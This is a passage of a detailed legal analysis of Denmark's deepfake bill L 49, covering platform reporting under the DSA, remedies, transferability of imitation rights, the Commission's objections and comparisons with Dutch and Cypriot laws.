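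The moderator can't look up whether the teacher consented. But under the ministry's rule the publisher must prove consent, so the platform could ask the pupil for evidence and remove the video if he has none. The ministry wrote this rule with disputes between the publisher and the imitated person in mind and didn't say that platforms must apply it, but they would have little reason to make the teacher prove that there was no consent.

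*Owning the Self*, by the law firm Schjødt, argues that placing the protection in copyright law has a further advantage, because it lets Denmark use familiar enforcement tools, including existing practice on notice and takedown. This is largely right for performers, since the draft gives them several of the ordinary copyright tools. It is less convincing for the teacher. Article 16 works the same way for all illegal content, so her report would be just as strong if section 73a were in a separate act.

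### If the platform refuses

The teacher has at least six months to challenge a refusal through the platform's internal complaints system. The system must be free, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. Small companies are exempt, so a local discussion forum might not have such a system.

She can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies charge users little or nothing and normally have 90 days to decide, but their decisions don't bind the platform. She doesn't have to try either route before she goes to court.

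If she thinks the platform is breaking the DSA, for example by never answering reports, she can complain to Denmark's Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the regulation. The coordinator would normally pass her complaint to its Irish counterpart. This may lead to an investigation of how the platform handles reports in general, but it isn't a quick way to get one video removed.

These procedures are slow compared with how fast a video spreads. Students at a school could see the video and forget it before a dispute body finds that the platform should have removed it. Most of the practical value of section 73a therefore depends on the platform's first decision.

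### When the platform becomes liable

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal material that its users store as long as it doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it stays exempt only if it acts quickly to remove or block the material. A clear report from the teacher would give the platform that knowledge, but only about the video she reported.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter *European Digital Compliance* reports that the EU's Court of Justice clarified on 16 June 2026 when a host can lose the exemption. The court repeated its earlier case law, notably *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), in which it held that eBay could not rely on the exemption if it had played an active role that gave it knowledge of or control over sellers' offers, for instance by promoting them. The same applied if eBay knew of facts that should have made the illegality clear to a careful business.

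Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make the platform liable. The teacher would still have to show that the platform itself broke Danish law, and section 73a applies to whoever makes the imitation available, which is primarily the pupil. Copyright law may help her, since the ministry borrowed the concept of "making available" from it. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a video platform can itself be communicating a work to the public if it knows that a particular upload is illegal and doesn't promptly remove it. A Danish court could reason similarly about a platform that ignored the teacher's report.

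The Irish regulator and, for the largest platforms, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. They would look for failures in the company's procedures, and one wrong decision about a video would rarely be enough for a fine. No Danish court would impose a fine in her case, under section 73a or otherwise.

The bill's new reason for removing a video doesn't help people who give up halfway through the reporting form. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content, and that their appeals systems didn't let users explain their case properly. Meta, which owns both, disagreed.

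### No deadline and no general duty to filter

The notified draft doesn't set a deadline in hours for platforms to remove an imitation, unlike the American Take It Down Act, which sets a 48-hour limit for intimate images. It also doesn't require platforms to look for imitations of ordinary people before anyone reports them. In the message it sent with the draft, available as the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2025), the Danish government wrote that the bill would impose no additional commitments on online services, but that people could report more content as illegal.

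Denmark probably couldn't have added a deadline for removal. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to replace different national rules on how platforms handle illegal content. Germany had a law requiring large networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, but it repealed most of that law when the DSA took full effect. Article 8 also forbids member states from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post.

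Section 52c treats performers differently. If the pop singer Freja has given YouTube enough information to recognise imitations of her singing, YouTube may have to try to keep them from appearing, while the teacher has to wait until a video appears and then find it.

### Hundreds of fake posts

Article 16 requires somebody to tell the platform where each post is, which is a problem when there are many, as with the hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge. If it takes five minutes to find a post, copy its address and fill in the form, reporting 300 posts takes 25 hours. New posts may appear in the meantime, and the platform has no duty under Article 16 to connect them with the old ones. A politician can give this work to an assistant, but someone without staff, such as a teacher, would have to do it in her own time.

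Section 73a might not cover all the posts. A fake post that puts an invented quotation beneath a genuine photograph of Hønge is not a realistic digital imitation, because only the text is false. Someone reporting hundreds of posts would have to sort them first or risk being told that some aren't illegal under the rule.

The DSA has a few tools for dealing with large numbers of posts. Platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise. After a warning, platforms must also suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. Suspensions would help if a handful of accounts had published most of the Hønge posts, but much less if hundreds of people had each published one.

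Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks to public debate and elections. If a platform's design helps fake political posts spread, the Commission can investigate the design without waiting for Hønge to report every post. Such investigations may do more than section 73a to limit the spread of these posts, though they often take years.

A court order can deal with copies more effectively than a report to the platform can. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post and others like it. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove identical posts, and posts with essentially the same message if the host can find them without assessing each one itself. Such an order works well against exact copies of a video but less well against AI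 imitations, because somebody can generate a new video with a different background and different words in a minute, and a person or a court would have to assess the new version.

### Claiming money

If the teacher knows who posted the video, she can sue him. The injured party is responsible for pursuing the matter, according to *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a summary of the proposal by the Swedish law firm Lindahl.

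Danish law distinguishes between *erstatning*, which covers financial loss, and *godtgørelse*, which compensates for non-financial harm such as humiliation. Section 73a provides for neither, so the teacher would have to rely on the general law of damages. She could claim lost income if she can show that she lost work because of the video. For most victims, compensation for non-financial harm matters more. Section 26 of the Danish Liability for Damages Act provides for it when somebody is responsible for an unlawful violation of another person's freedom, peace, honour or person.

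A breach of section 73a probably wouldn't always satisfy this test. A video in which the teacher insults her class clearly attacks her honour. A flattering fake photograph of her receiving a prize also clearly breaches section 73a, but a court may well find that it didn't violate her seriously enough to justify a payment. Danish courts also tend to award modest sums for non-financial harm, so even if the teacher wins, she might receive too little money to justify the effort of suing.

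Performers would have a stronger claim to compensation because the draft adds section 65a to section 83 of the Copyright Act. Freja could demand reasonable payment for the use itself. If a licence for an AI song in her voice would have cost 50,000 kroner, that figure would be a natural starting point, even if she couldn't prove any lost sales. She could also claim further losses, and the court would have to take the infringer's unfair profits into account.

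| | General protection (section 73a) | Performers' protection (section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the use | Not under the Copyright Act | Yes, a reasonable fee |
| Financial loss | General law of damages | Section 83 |
| Non-financial harm | General law, if the violation is serious enough | Section 83 |
| Court order to remove copies | Section 84 | Section 84 |
| Fine or prison | No | No |

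The difference is hard to justify when somebody makes money from an ordinary person's face or voice. If a bank cloned the voice of Henrik, the retired football coach, for an advertisement without asking him, it would save the same kind of fee as a company that cloned Freja. Henrik could rely on the unwritten rule against the commercial use of people's pictures, which the ministry explicitly kept in force. But he would have to argue that a rule from cases about photographs also applies to his voice, which seems unnecessary when the act already protects voices.

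Neither protection carries a criminal penalty, even for people who import unlawful imitations of performances. This protects somebody who thoughtlessly shares a funny video, but it also means the police would not investigate a breach of section 73a alone. If the account is anonymous, the teacher has to find out who is behind it, and platforms often won't disclose this without a court order.

The EU's rules on enforcing intellectual property may not help much with identifying infringers. They let courts order companies to disclose infringers' names and addresses in some cases, but in *Constantin Film v YouTube* (2020), the Court of Justice held that "addresses" doesn't include users' email or IP addresses, which are often all a platform has.

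Ask Hesby Holm of Digital Accountability told Tech Policy Press that making deepfakes should be a criminal offence, which goes further than the bill, and called the DSA "after-effect regulation". His criticism fits the teacher's situation, in which nearly every remedy begins after people have seen the video. But a general offence of making deepfakes would also cover someone who puts a friend's face on a film hero and shows it only to that friend. The existing offence for sexual material is easier to defend because it covers the imitations that do harm even in private.

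### Section 84 and the question about hosting services

Section 84 of the Copyright Act lets courts order that unlawful copies be withdrawn from the market, destroyed or handed over to the injured party. These remedies suit physical copies, such as pirated records, better than a video on a social network. The notified draft therefore adds an order to remove a copy "from the medium on which it is made available", and extends section 84 to cover section 73a. Photographers and record companies could also seek the new order when somebody has posted their material illegally.

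The section doesn't require intent or negligence for an order, so the teacher could also get one against a colleague who believed the video was genuine. But the court must check that the order is proportionate and consider other people's interests. The infringer normally pays the costs.

The notified draft of L 49 does not exclude hosting services from section 84, so the claim that the bill does is puzzling. Such an exclusion would prevent courts from using the new order against social networks, which are hosting services and the companies the bill is mainly about. The ministry wrote in its notes that "media" includes social media platforms, content-sharing services and file-sharing services. Denmark also listed the new order among the bill's effects on online services when it described the draft to the European Commission.

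It is not entirely clear from the draft who has to carry out the order. Section 84 is about copies and mentions the infringer's costs, but the ministry didn't explain whether a court can direct the order at a platform that has done nothing wrong. On a narrow reading, only the pupil would have to delete the video. The notes better support a wider reading, under which the platform would have to delete it too. The DSA allows this, because Article 6 leaves courts free to order a host to end an infringement even when the host isn't liable.

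An exclusion in L 49 would therefore be a change from the notified draft. The government might have made this change to show that it was not adding to platforms' duties, which was one of the Commission's concerns, or to leave removal entirely to the DSA. Either reason would be understandable, but EU law doesn't seem to require the exclusion, and it would take away the remedy that victims need most when a platform refuses to act and the uploader is anonymous.

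They could still seek a temporary injunction under the Danish Administration of Justice Act. A court can issue one before the main case if the claimant shows that she probably has the right she claims and that waiting would defeat its purpose. Danish courts have issued such orders against companies that only carried other people's material. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the telecommunications company Telenor to block access to the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. The teacher would probably need this faster procedure in any case, since a final judgment under section 84 could take more than a year.

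### What Danish law can require of a platform in Ireland

The bill applies only on Danish territory. If the platform hides the teacher's video from users in Denmark, a former pupil who has moved to Malmö, Sweden, can still watch it and describe it to everybody at home. Users in Denmark can often get around the block with software that makes them appear to be abroad.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the Court of Justice held that the EU's e-commerce rules don't stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. But the DSA requires that an order reach no further than necessary, and a Danish court would struggle to justify a worldwide order under a statute that Denmark describes as limited to its own territory.

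The EU's e-Commerce Directive sets a separate limit, the country-of-origin rule. An online service mainly has to follow the law of the member state where it is established, and other member states may restrict it only in particular cases and for specific reasons. Most large American and Chinese platforms have their European head offices in Ireland. The rule doesn't protect the pupil, who is a private person in Denmark.

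In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court of Justice applied the rule to an Austrian law that required platforms to set up procedures for handling illegal content. It held that Austria couldn't impose such general duties on a category of services based in other member states. A Danish law requiring all social networks to remove deepfakes within 24 hours would have faced the same objection.

According to the preamble to the DSA, however, an order against specific illegal content, such as a single video, doesn't in principle restrict a service's freedom to operate across borders, so the country-of-origin rule doesn't apply to it. A Danish court should therefore be able to order an Irish platform to remove the teacher's video in Denmark.

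Claiming money from the platform would be harder. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), a case about personality rights, the Court of Justice held that an online service must not face stricter requirements than its home country's law imposes. The platform could argue that Irish law has no equivalent of section 73a and that it would not have been liable there for keeping the video online. The teacher might reply that the video was also defamatory under Irish law, but section 73a was supposed to spare her from having to make that kind of argument.

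The directive exempts copyright and neighbouring rights from the country-of-origin rule, so the ministry's description of the new rights could matter. The ministry wrote in its notes that section 73a is neither copyright nor one of the Act's neighbouring rights, and that one of the new rights belongs among personal rights. That description is fair, but it makes the exemption difficult for the teacher to use. Freja has a better chance of using it, because section 65a looks much more like a neighbouring right.

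### The Commission's comments

Denmark notified the Commission of its plans twice. It withdrew the first notification on 22 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Premature closure of the notification procedure* (2025), and sent the second nine days later. The Commission replied on 3 February 2026.

Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026) gives the most detailed account and quotes from the letter. Communia had argued against the Danish approach in the consultation, so it had an interest in emphasising the criticism, but Digital Policy Alert's neutral summary describes the same main objections to the performers' protection. *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026) also reported that the Commission saw a risk that the bill would breach EU rules and expand platforms' liability.

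The Commission invited Denmark to consider instruments other than copyright legislation for the general protection. It thought that applying concepts such as "making available to the public" to a person's face or voice would cause serious inconsistencies, because EU law had developed them for works and similar material. The pupils' class chat illustrates the difficulty.

The Commission had more specific legal objections to the performers' protection. It found that Denmark hadn't made clear what an "imitation" of a performance is or how it relates to a reproduction, which EU law already regulates. The Danish authorities had apparently described a digital imitation as "a manipulated reproduction" of the performance.

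If an imitation is a kind of reproduction, the EU's rules on performers' rights apply, including the directive on how long those rights last. Protection for 50 years after the performer's death would then be too long, because the directive generally counts from the performance or its publication. The Commission asked Denmark to review the period for this reason. If an imitation is something new, Denmark has more freedom to choose the period, but it is harder to explain why imitations should fall under section 52c, the EU-based rule on content-sharing platforms.

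The Commission also thought that section 52c could disrupt the internal market by in effect requiring filtering, and it reminded Denmark to keep a fair balance between fundamental rights. Filters could upset that balance because they can't easily tell a deceptive AI song from an obvious parody. The Court of Justice had already warned in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) that filters are incompatible with freedom of expression if they can't distinguish properly between lawful and unlawful uploads.

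These objections could affect an ordinary report. The DSA defines illegal content as content that breaks EU law or a member state's law "which is in compliance with Union law". If Freja's heirs reported an imitation 40 years after her death, a platform could answer that Denmark wasn't allowed to protect her performances for so long, so the imitation isn't illegal under the DSA. This argument would be weaker against the teacher because, as far as the published accounts show, the Commission criticised the legal form of her protection more than the idea of protecting her.

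The Commission also chose the milder response of sending comments. A "detailed opinion" under the 2015 directive would have made Denmark wait longer before adopting the law. Once the law is in force, the Commission could still take Denmark to the Court of Justice, and a Danish court would have to set aside any part that conflicts with EU law.

L 49 would still amend the Copyright Act, so Denmark did not accept the invitation to regulate imitations outside copyright law. The bill also keeps the separate protection for artists. Press reports from October 2026 mention no change to the 50-year period or to platforms' responsibility for imitations of performances.

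Denmark may have to notify the Commission again if the government or the Folketing wants stricter rules for platforms than those in the notified draft. The 2015 directive requires this when a member state significantly changes the scope of a draft or adds new requirements. Easing the rules for platforms would probably not require a new notification, but adding a removal deadline probably would. The new three-month wait would then prevent the law from taking effect at the turn of the year, when Stampe hopes it will.

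## Whether copyright law is the right place for the protection

Stampe kept the protection in the Copyright Act although the European Commission had invited Denmark to consider other kinds of legislation for the general rule. Even the specialist press has had trouble classifying the result. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) refers to "personality rights" in its headline and "automatic IP rights" in the line below. People can sell most intellectual property (IP) rights, but normally not their personality rights. This difference could matter a lot to somebody who signs a contract, though it hardly matters to the teacher when she reports the video.

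The provisions discussed here come from the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, unless another version is named.

### A face is not a work

Section 1 of the current Copyright Act, available from Retsinformation, gives copyright to whoever produces a literary or artistic work. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a work must reflect its author's free and creative choices. A person's natural facial features do not result from such choices, so they do not meet this test.

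A face can have a copyrightable work on it, though. In 2011 the tattoo artist Victor Whitmill sued Warner Bros. because an actor in *The Hangover Part II* wore a copy of the tattoo that Whitmill had designed for the boxer Mike Tyson's face. The claim belonged to Whitmill rather than Tyson, and the parties settled.

Section 73a covers only the publication of realistic digital imitations. Contrary to many headlines, it does not give Danes copyright in their faces. Such a copyright would let a teacher stop a colleague from posting a genuine photo of her at the summer party, and her heirs could do the same for 70 years after her death.

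The section looks more like a neighbouring right, because it protects something other than a work, requires consent for making it available to the public and lasts for a fixed number of years. But neighbouring rights usually reward effort or investment, such as a singer's performance or a record company's spending on a studio, and the teacher would be protected without contributing either.

The ministry placed the new rule, section 73a, between sections 73 and 74, outside the chapter on neighbouring rights. The rule has more in common with those two sections than with neighbouring rights. Section 73 forbids publishing a work under a title or pseudonym that people could confuse with an earlier work or its author. Section 74 forbids putting an artist's name on a work of art without the artist's consent. Both sections exist to prevent false impressions about who made a work, and people don't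 earn a living by licensing them. Section 73a is similarly meant to prevent false impressions about what someone said.

The ministry also proposed renaming the statute the "Copyright etc. Act". It explained that the new rights should not count as copyright and that the Act already contained rights other than copyright. The July 2025 draft, which the copyright researcher Schirru published in a machine translation, did not change the title. The ministry called the change purely technical, and it does not affect anyone's rights. It may still have been a small concession to critics, who had pointed out over the summer that a face isn't copyright material.

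### The ministry's reasons

The ministry gave two reasons for choosing the Copyright Act. It considered the general protection closely related to the performers' protection, and it pointed out that the Act already regulates much of the material people use to make imitations.

The first reason is fair, because somebody who makes an AI imitation of the pop singer Freja may break section 65a or section 73a, depending on whether she seems to be singing or talking, and her lawyer will want to read the two rules together. But Danish statutes often refer to each other, so the ministry could have put only the performers' rule in the Copyright Act.

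The second reason is weaker. The Act protects the photographer who took the teacher's portrait, which does little for the teacher. The Act also regulates books, and people defame each other in books, but that would be a poor reason to move defamation law into the Act.

One partial exception is section 60, which the ministry mentioned in its account of existing law. It bars a photographer from publishing a commissioned portrait without permission from the person who ordered it. Even this rule protects the customer rather than the person portrayed. If a mother orders a portrait of her grown-up son, the photographer needs her permission under section 60, not his.

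Schirru calls the Danish approach uncommon, because many countries already have laws on personality rights and personal data, and copyright normally covers creative expression. But it has precedents in Italy, whose 1941 copyright act has rules on portraits, and in Germany, which put the right to one's own picture in its 1907 act on copyright in art and photography. German lawyers still treat that right as a personality right, so a copyright act can evidently create other kinds of rights too.

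Jakob Plesner Mathiasen, Johannes Stilhoff and Astrid Christine Bay, lawyers at the Danish firm Gorrissen Federspiel, discuss the bill in a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, *Deepfakes: Can you "copyright" a person?* (2025). They accept that the subject belongs to personality rights, and write that placing the protection in the Copyright Act "does not turn it into an actual copyright". In their view, the ministry chose that Act mainly because the protection touches interests that are already central to copyright law. They don't list all of these interests, but they mention protection against free-riding on the economic goodwill that somebody else has built up.

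Their best argument is that the bill makes the law more certain. Danish personality rights come from scattered provisions and court decisions, which has left people unsure how far the protection extends, how long it lasts and how to enforce it. A written rule helps with all three. But "codify", their word for what the bill does, is a little strong because the ministry kept the unwritten principles in force.

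The argument supports having a statute, and many critics agree with the ministry on that. It does not show that the rule had to be in the Copyright Act, because a short separate act on digital imitations could have contained the same definition, 50-year period and court orders.

### Stopping use or selling it

In the best-known objection, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog on 6 August 2025, Dutch copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz argues that copyright exists to promote licensed use, whereas a right against deepfakes is meant to stop use. He also criticised a Dutch draft law, which *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares with the Danish one.

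In October 2025, Katrine Daugaard of Liberal Alliance asked the culture minister to explain the apparent paradox of using copyright law, a framework for sharing and payment, to prevent sharing (Kulturudvalget, *Spørgsmål 26*, 2025). Kulturudvalget's register entry lists the question as unanswered. The ministry sent the notified draft to Brussels 17 days after she asked. It explained its choice of statute in the notes but didn't address the paradox there.

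Hugenholtz's description of copyright is broadly right. Copyright lets authors refuse uses of their work, and most eventually prefer to be paid, but some use it to keep things private. In 1987 the novelist J. D. Salinger relied on it to stop a biographer from quoting his unpublished letters, and he was not seeking a better price. Danish authors can also object to demeaning uses of their work.

His description of the new right fits section 73a better than section 65a. In the agreement published by Kulturministeriet, the nine parties said they wanted a legal basis that anyone can use to get imitations removed. The ministry then used copyright's concept of publication in section 73a but very few of its commercial rules. It kept the section out of collective licensing, gave people a right to withdraw consent and left out the reasonable fee that copyright holders can claim after an infringement.

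For section 65a, the ministry did adopt copyright's mechanisms, including collective licences. The paradox mostly disappears here, because Freja may want to stop one AI song and earn money from the next. Hugenholtz's objection then becomes a warning that a market in imitations might harm performers, a more serious problem than the choice of statute.

Daugaard also asked why the ministry had linked the new rights to Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the source of section 52c on content-sharing platforms. The link exists only for performers. Putting section 73a in the same statute as section 52c wouldn't bring it under Article 17, which covers authors, performers, record and film producers, and broadcasters, but not the teacher.

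EU law gives performers rights over recordings of their actual performances, so the ministry needed a national rule to extend the article to imitations. COMMUNIA reported that the Commission criticised this extension.

### What people could sell, leave to heirs or lose to an employer

A March 2026 article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, made a related objection. It contrasts a marketable right with personality rights, which people cannot transfer. On this view, a company shouldn't be able to buy a right that protects somebody's dignity.

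The contrast is sharper in theory than in practice. Actors and athletes routinely sell permission to use their pictures in advertisements, and the Danish rule from the Buster Larsen case exists partly because people can charge for such permission. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Marlene Dietrich's daughter claim compensation after a company had used the dead actress's name and picture commercially. But personality rights normally prevent people from permanently selling control over the use of their faces.

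The notified draft gives different answers for the two protections.

| | General protection (section 73a) | Performers' protection (section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person sell the whole right? | Probably not | Yes |
| Can the person license it for good? | Only as long as they don't withdraw consent | Yes |
| Can heirs inherit it? | Unclear | Yes |
| Can creditors seize it from the person? | Probably not | No |
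| Does an employer get it automatically? | No | Probably not |
| Does Article 17 apply? | No | Yes, through a Danish rule |

The first answer depends on one awkward sentence in the notes to section 73a, where the ministry wrote that people may transfer "the consent and right to subsequent use of the imitation" by agreement. This could mean that Henrik, the retired football coach, can come close to selling the right by handing all of it to an agency, which would then decide who may imitate him.

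It could also mean only that an electricity company with Henrik's permission to use his voice might pass this permission on to the firm that buys its business, if their contract allows it. This narrower reading fits the rest of the draft better, because section 73a requires "the consent of the person being imitated", and an agency isn't that person. Consent must also be specific and informed, and Henrik can't give informed consent to advertisements that the agency hasn't thought of yet.

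Even on the broad reading, he could change his mind, because people may withdraw consent at any time. Verfassungsblog's objection is therefore mostly wrong about section 73a. The ministry made the mistake easy to make by failing to state that the right itself cannot be transferred and that people can only give permission for particular uses.

The objection is right about section 65a, because a performer can permanently sell the right to imitations. The ministry also applied copyright's rule on creditors, section 62 of the Act, which stops them from seizing an author's right while the author or the heirs still hold it. If Freja goes bankrupt, the bank can't take over the right to imitations of her voice. But section 62 doesn't protect a company that has bought the right from her, so the right could end up among the assets if that company fails.

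A less obvious risk is that employers could claim their employees' rights under section 65a. The Copyright Act automatically transfers rights in computer programs from employees to employers, but the ministry didn't apply that rule to section 65a. Danish courts have also developed an unwritten rule that employers acquire the rights they need for their ordinary business. A theatre with actors on permanent contracts could try to use this rule to publish digital versions of them in roles they never played. It should lose, because publishing such versions isn't part of a theatre's ordinary business. The argument would become stronger if digital doubles became common, but a sentence in the notes to the bill could rule it out now.

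The rule wouldn't help an employer under section 73a. A school that employs a teacher would still need her specific consent before publishing a digital copy of her.

### Criminal law instead

Justitia, the think tank that criticised the misinformation limit, would rather deal with harmful deepfakes through criminal law. There is a good case for this, because the Criminal Code's rule on identity abuse covers only improper manipulation and so is limited to clear wrongdoing, while section 73a sets a general ban with exceptions for satire.

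Criminal law would also work with the DSA, which, as Karttunen explains, applies to content that is illegal under EU or national law. The government already had a law that people could cite, so it didn't need a new one if that was its only aim.

The best reply is in the IPKat post, which argues that the most serious imitations, such as pornographic deepfakes, are usually clearly illegal and can already be removed quickly under Danish criminal law. The post sees the bill as a way to create the same clarity for imitations below the criminal threshold. If a bakery publishes a friendly video in which an AI clone of a teacher praises its rye bread, the teacher should be able to have it removed, but prosecuting the baker would be excessive.

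Criminal liability also normally depends on what the offender intended, which a moderator can't see. And if the Folketing made all the conduct in section 73a a crime, somebody who shared a fake in good faith might have to rely on a prosecutor's leniency. Justitia presumably wants a narrower offence, but that would leave the bread video online.

A civil rule outside the Copyright Act would spare careless people a criminal record and remove the need to explain what the protection has to do with copyright. B.T. described Stampe's aim as securing the right to one's own body and voice, and most people would not look first in the Copyright Act for such a right.

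Moving the rule out of copyright law would have drawbacks, however. Danish lawyers know what "making available to the public" means because courts have spent decades interpreting it in copyright cases. A new act would have to define the phrase or refer back to copyright law. New wording could improve the rule by settling whether a class chat counts as public. But moving the rule now would also delay it, and might require another notification to Brussels. The teacher is better off getting protection in 2027, even in a slightly unsuitable act, than waiting until 2029 for a better placed rule.

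### A young actor sells his digital double

Whether people can sell the right permanently matters more than which statute contains it. Suppose Emil is 22, has had three small television parts and is two months behind on his rent. After the law takes effect, a film company offers him 40,000 kroner to scan his face, body and voice, and he signs a contract granting it the exclusive right to publish imitations of him "in all media, forever".

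If the right were pure property, like a flat, Emil's transfer of it to the company would be final. Eight years later, he is famous, and the company has put his digital double in four films and a beer advertisement and owes him nothing. He can still act in front of a camera, because the law covers only digital imitations. But another studio that wants to cast him and make him look 20 years younger digitally may need the first company's permission. That company could refuse, or sell the double to somebody he has never met.

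There is a real argument for letting Emil sell. He is an adult, he needed the money, and the company took a risk too, because most young actors never become famous. Suppose it scans 100 actors for 40,000 kroner each, or four million in total. If one of them becomes a star whose double earns ten million and the other doubles earn nothing, the average scan brings in 100,000 kroner before the company's other costs. An actor with savings might have held out for more than 40,000, but Emil had to pay his rent. He also sold when nobody, including him, could know how much his scan would be worth.

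Under a pure personality right, Emil could permit particular uses but could never give up the final decision. After the second film he could tell the company to stop, so he would be safer at 30. But the company would know this before it made its offer, so it might pay him only 10,000 kroner at 22, or nothing until it had a specific film in mind. It would also hesitate to build a series around a double that could become unusable halfway through.

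Under the notified draft, Emil's protection depends on what the double does. When it plays a role, it imitates an artistic performance, so section 65a probably applies and he has sold the right. When it appears as Emil himself and recommends a beer, section 73a fits better. "In all media, forever" is far too vague to count as specific consent under that section, so the company would have to ask him about the advertisement. Emil can therefore refuse the beer advertisement but not the film roles, even though he earns his living by acting.

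Section 65a gives Emil somewhat more protection than the owner of a flat who has sold too cheaply. The ministry extended the Copyright Act's contract rules for authors to this right. The company can't transfer the right unless he agrees or such a transfer is usual or clearly part of the deal. He can object if it puts his double in a demeaning film. The EU's 2019 directive also entitles performers to ask for more money when their fee proves disproportionately low compared with what the company later earns. A Danish court would probably let Emil use the same principle for imitations, though the directive wasn't written for them. Courts can also change or set aside unreasonable terms in any contract under section 36 of the Danish Contracts Act.

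All of these rules depend on Emil making a complaint, and most of them require a lawyer. He can probably afford one if he becomes a star. If his career fails and the company uses his double as a background figure in low-budget series, the money at stake may be too little for any lawyer to take his case.

The right to withdraw consent has a similar weakness. Suppose Emil did specifically approve a beer advertisement but withdraws his consent just before it comes out. The company may then demand its money back and perhaps compensation for the wasted work. If it spent 300,000 kroner on the campaign, Emil may be able to pay if he is famous, but not if he still waits tables, so he will probably let the advertisement run. For people who can't afford to withdraw, a personality right with this rule is only slightly better protection than one they have sold.

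The Folketing could improve this without moving anything out of the Copyright Act. It could limit agreements on digital doubles to, for example, seven years, and give performers a share of the income that they can't sign away. It could also cap what people owe when they withdraw consent under section 73a. Companies would then offer less money up front, perhaps 25,000 kroner instead of 40,000, and some would make no offer at all. That would be a real loss for somebody in Emil's position, but he could negotiate again at 29, when he would know roughly how much companies will pay to use his face.

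## How other countries protect faces and voices

The bakery's video, in which an AI clone of the teacher praises rye bread, is a good case for comparing countries because it is realistic but not sexual, and the teacher is a private person who never agreed to it. Some foreign laws would protect her at least as well as L 49, while others would not protect her at all. The comparison uses the notified draft of L 49.

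### Rights modelled on copyright

In October 2025 Rosemarijn Dral, a Dutch member of parliament for the liberal party VVD, proposed a neighbouring right in deepfakes. Her proposed *Wet naburig recht deepfakes van personen* would give everyone this right, whatever their nationality, until 70 years after their death.

The Dutch draft covers making a deepfake as well as publishing it. A baker who made a deepfake video of a teacher would need the teacher's written consent even if the baker never posted it. People who make or spread deepfakes without consent could also face criminal charges, which the Danish ministry ruled out. Valk (2026) points out in *Het naburig deepfakerecht voorbij* that the Dutch draft is narrower than the Danish bill in one respect, because it covers only material that AI has generated or manipulated.

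Dral's draft makes this right very hard to sell. A person can transfer it only to the producer of a particular film or sound recording, and only as far as the producer needs it to exploit that film or recording. Emil, the young actor, could not sign away his digital double "in all media, forever" for 40,000 kroner. The film company would get the rights only for the film it made the double for, and would need a new agreement with him for the beer advertisement and the sequels. He could also object to any deepfake that might harm his honour or name, even after agreeing to it. On this point the Dutch draft protects performers better than section 65a does, although it has no general right to withdraw consent.

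The weakest part of the draft is its payment rules. Dral extended several of the rules for performers to everybody, so ordinary people could in principle claim a share of collective payments. Norma, a Dutch organisation that collects money for performers, supported the draft but said this raised many questions. It would have to find and pay people who have never performed. Valk also objects that the payments would encourage companies to make more deepfakes instead of real performances.

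Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, welcomed the signal the draft law would send but did not think it would be effective against sexual deepfakes. It urged politicians to act against these deepfakes without waiting for the new law.

In January 2026, Dutch members of parliament asked the government when they could expect the Dutch bill (Tweede Kamer, 2026). On 13 May, the committee that advises the Dutch government on copyright opposed it. Bernt Hugenholtz thinks the European Commission's objections to the Danish proposal have ended the Dutch one's chances too. The Dutch bill was still a draft when Valk compared the two in the second half of 2026.

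Cyprus moved faster. In March 2026, a month after the Commission sent Denmark its comments, the Cypriot parliament adopted a law that closely follows the Danish proposal. SigmaLive's *Cyprus passes deepfake legislation to protect citizens* reports that Christos Christofidis of the left-wing party AKEL introduced it. The law has one section for performers and one for everybody. It requires express consent for publication, and its protection lasts for 50 years after death. It also has an exception for satire, with a limit for disinformation.

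According to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*, Cyprus was the first EU country to legislate expressly against deepfakes through copyright law, without a public consultation or a parliamentary debate. Unlike Denmark, it added criminal penalties. It set no rule on whether people can license or transfer the right. Cypriot copyright law generally allows authors to sell all the rights in their work, so a court might let an actor sell all the rights to his face. The Danish notes address this question, though they are unclear in places.

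The Cypriot law would be a real improvement for the teacher, because Cyprus has no general right to one's own image. The same provision adds less in Denmark, where marketing rules and case law on photographs already offer some protection.

The American examples of this technique are Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law. The IPKat post by the three Danish lawyers describes the ELVIS Act as one of a few outliers outside Europe.

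### Do performers want to license imitations?

A right that people can license is most useful to those who want to license it. Valk tested this by surveying more than 600 people who make music in the Netherlands, including composers, performers and producers. Of these, 474 answered a question about whether others may use their voice in deepfakes for benign purposes, such as art or satire.

About 59% would not allow it under any conditions. Another 24% would allow it only if they kept control over the result and were paid fairly. Payment alone was enough for 9%, control alone for 5%, and about 2% set no conditions. Even more, just over 70%, refused outright when it came to their faces and bodies.

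The answers are about a hypothetical use with no payment specified. Some of the 59% might change their minds if a company offered them 50,000 kroner, and Danish musicians may think differently. Still, the result fits poorly with section 65a, which lets an organisation license imitations of performers who never joined it unless they object. Most of the Dutch musicians wanted either the final decision themselves or a say in each case. Only about 5% would leave the decision entirely to an organisation.

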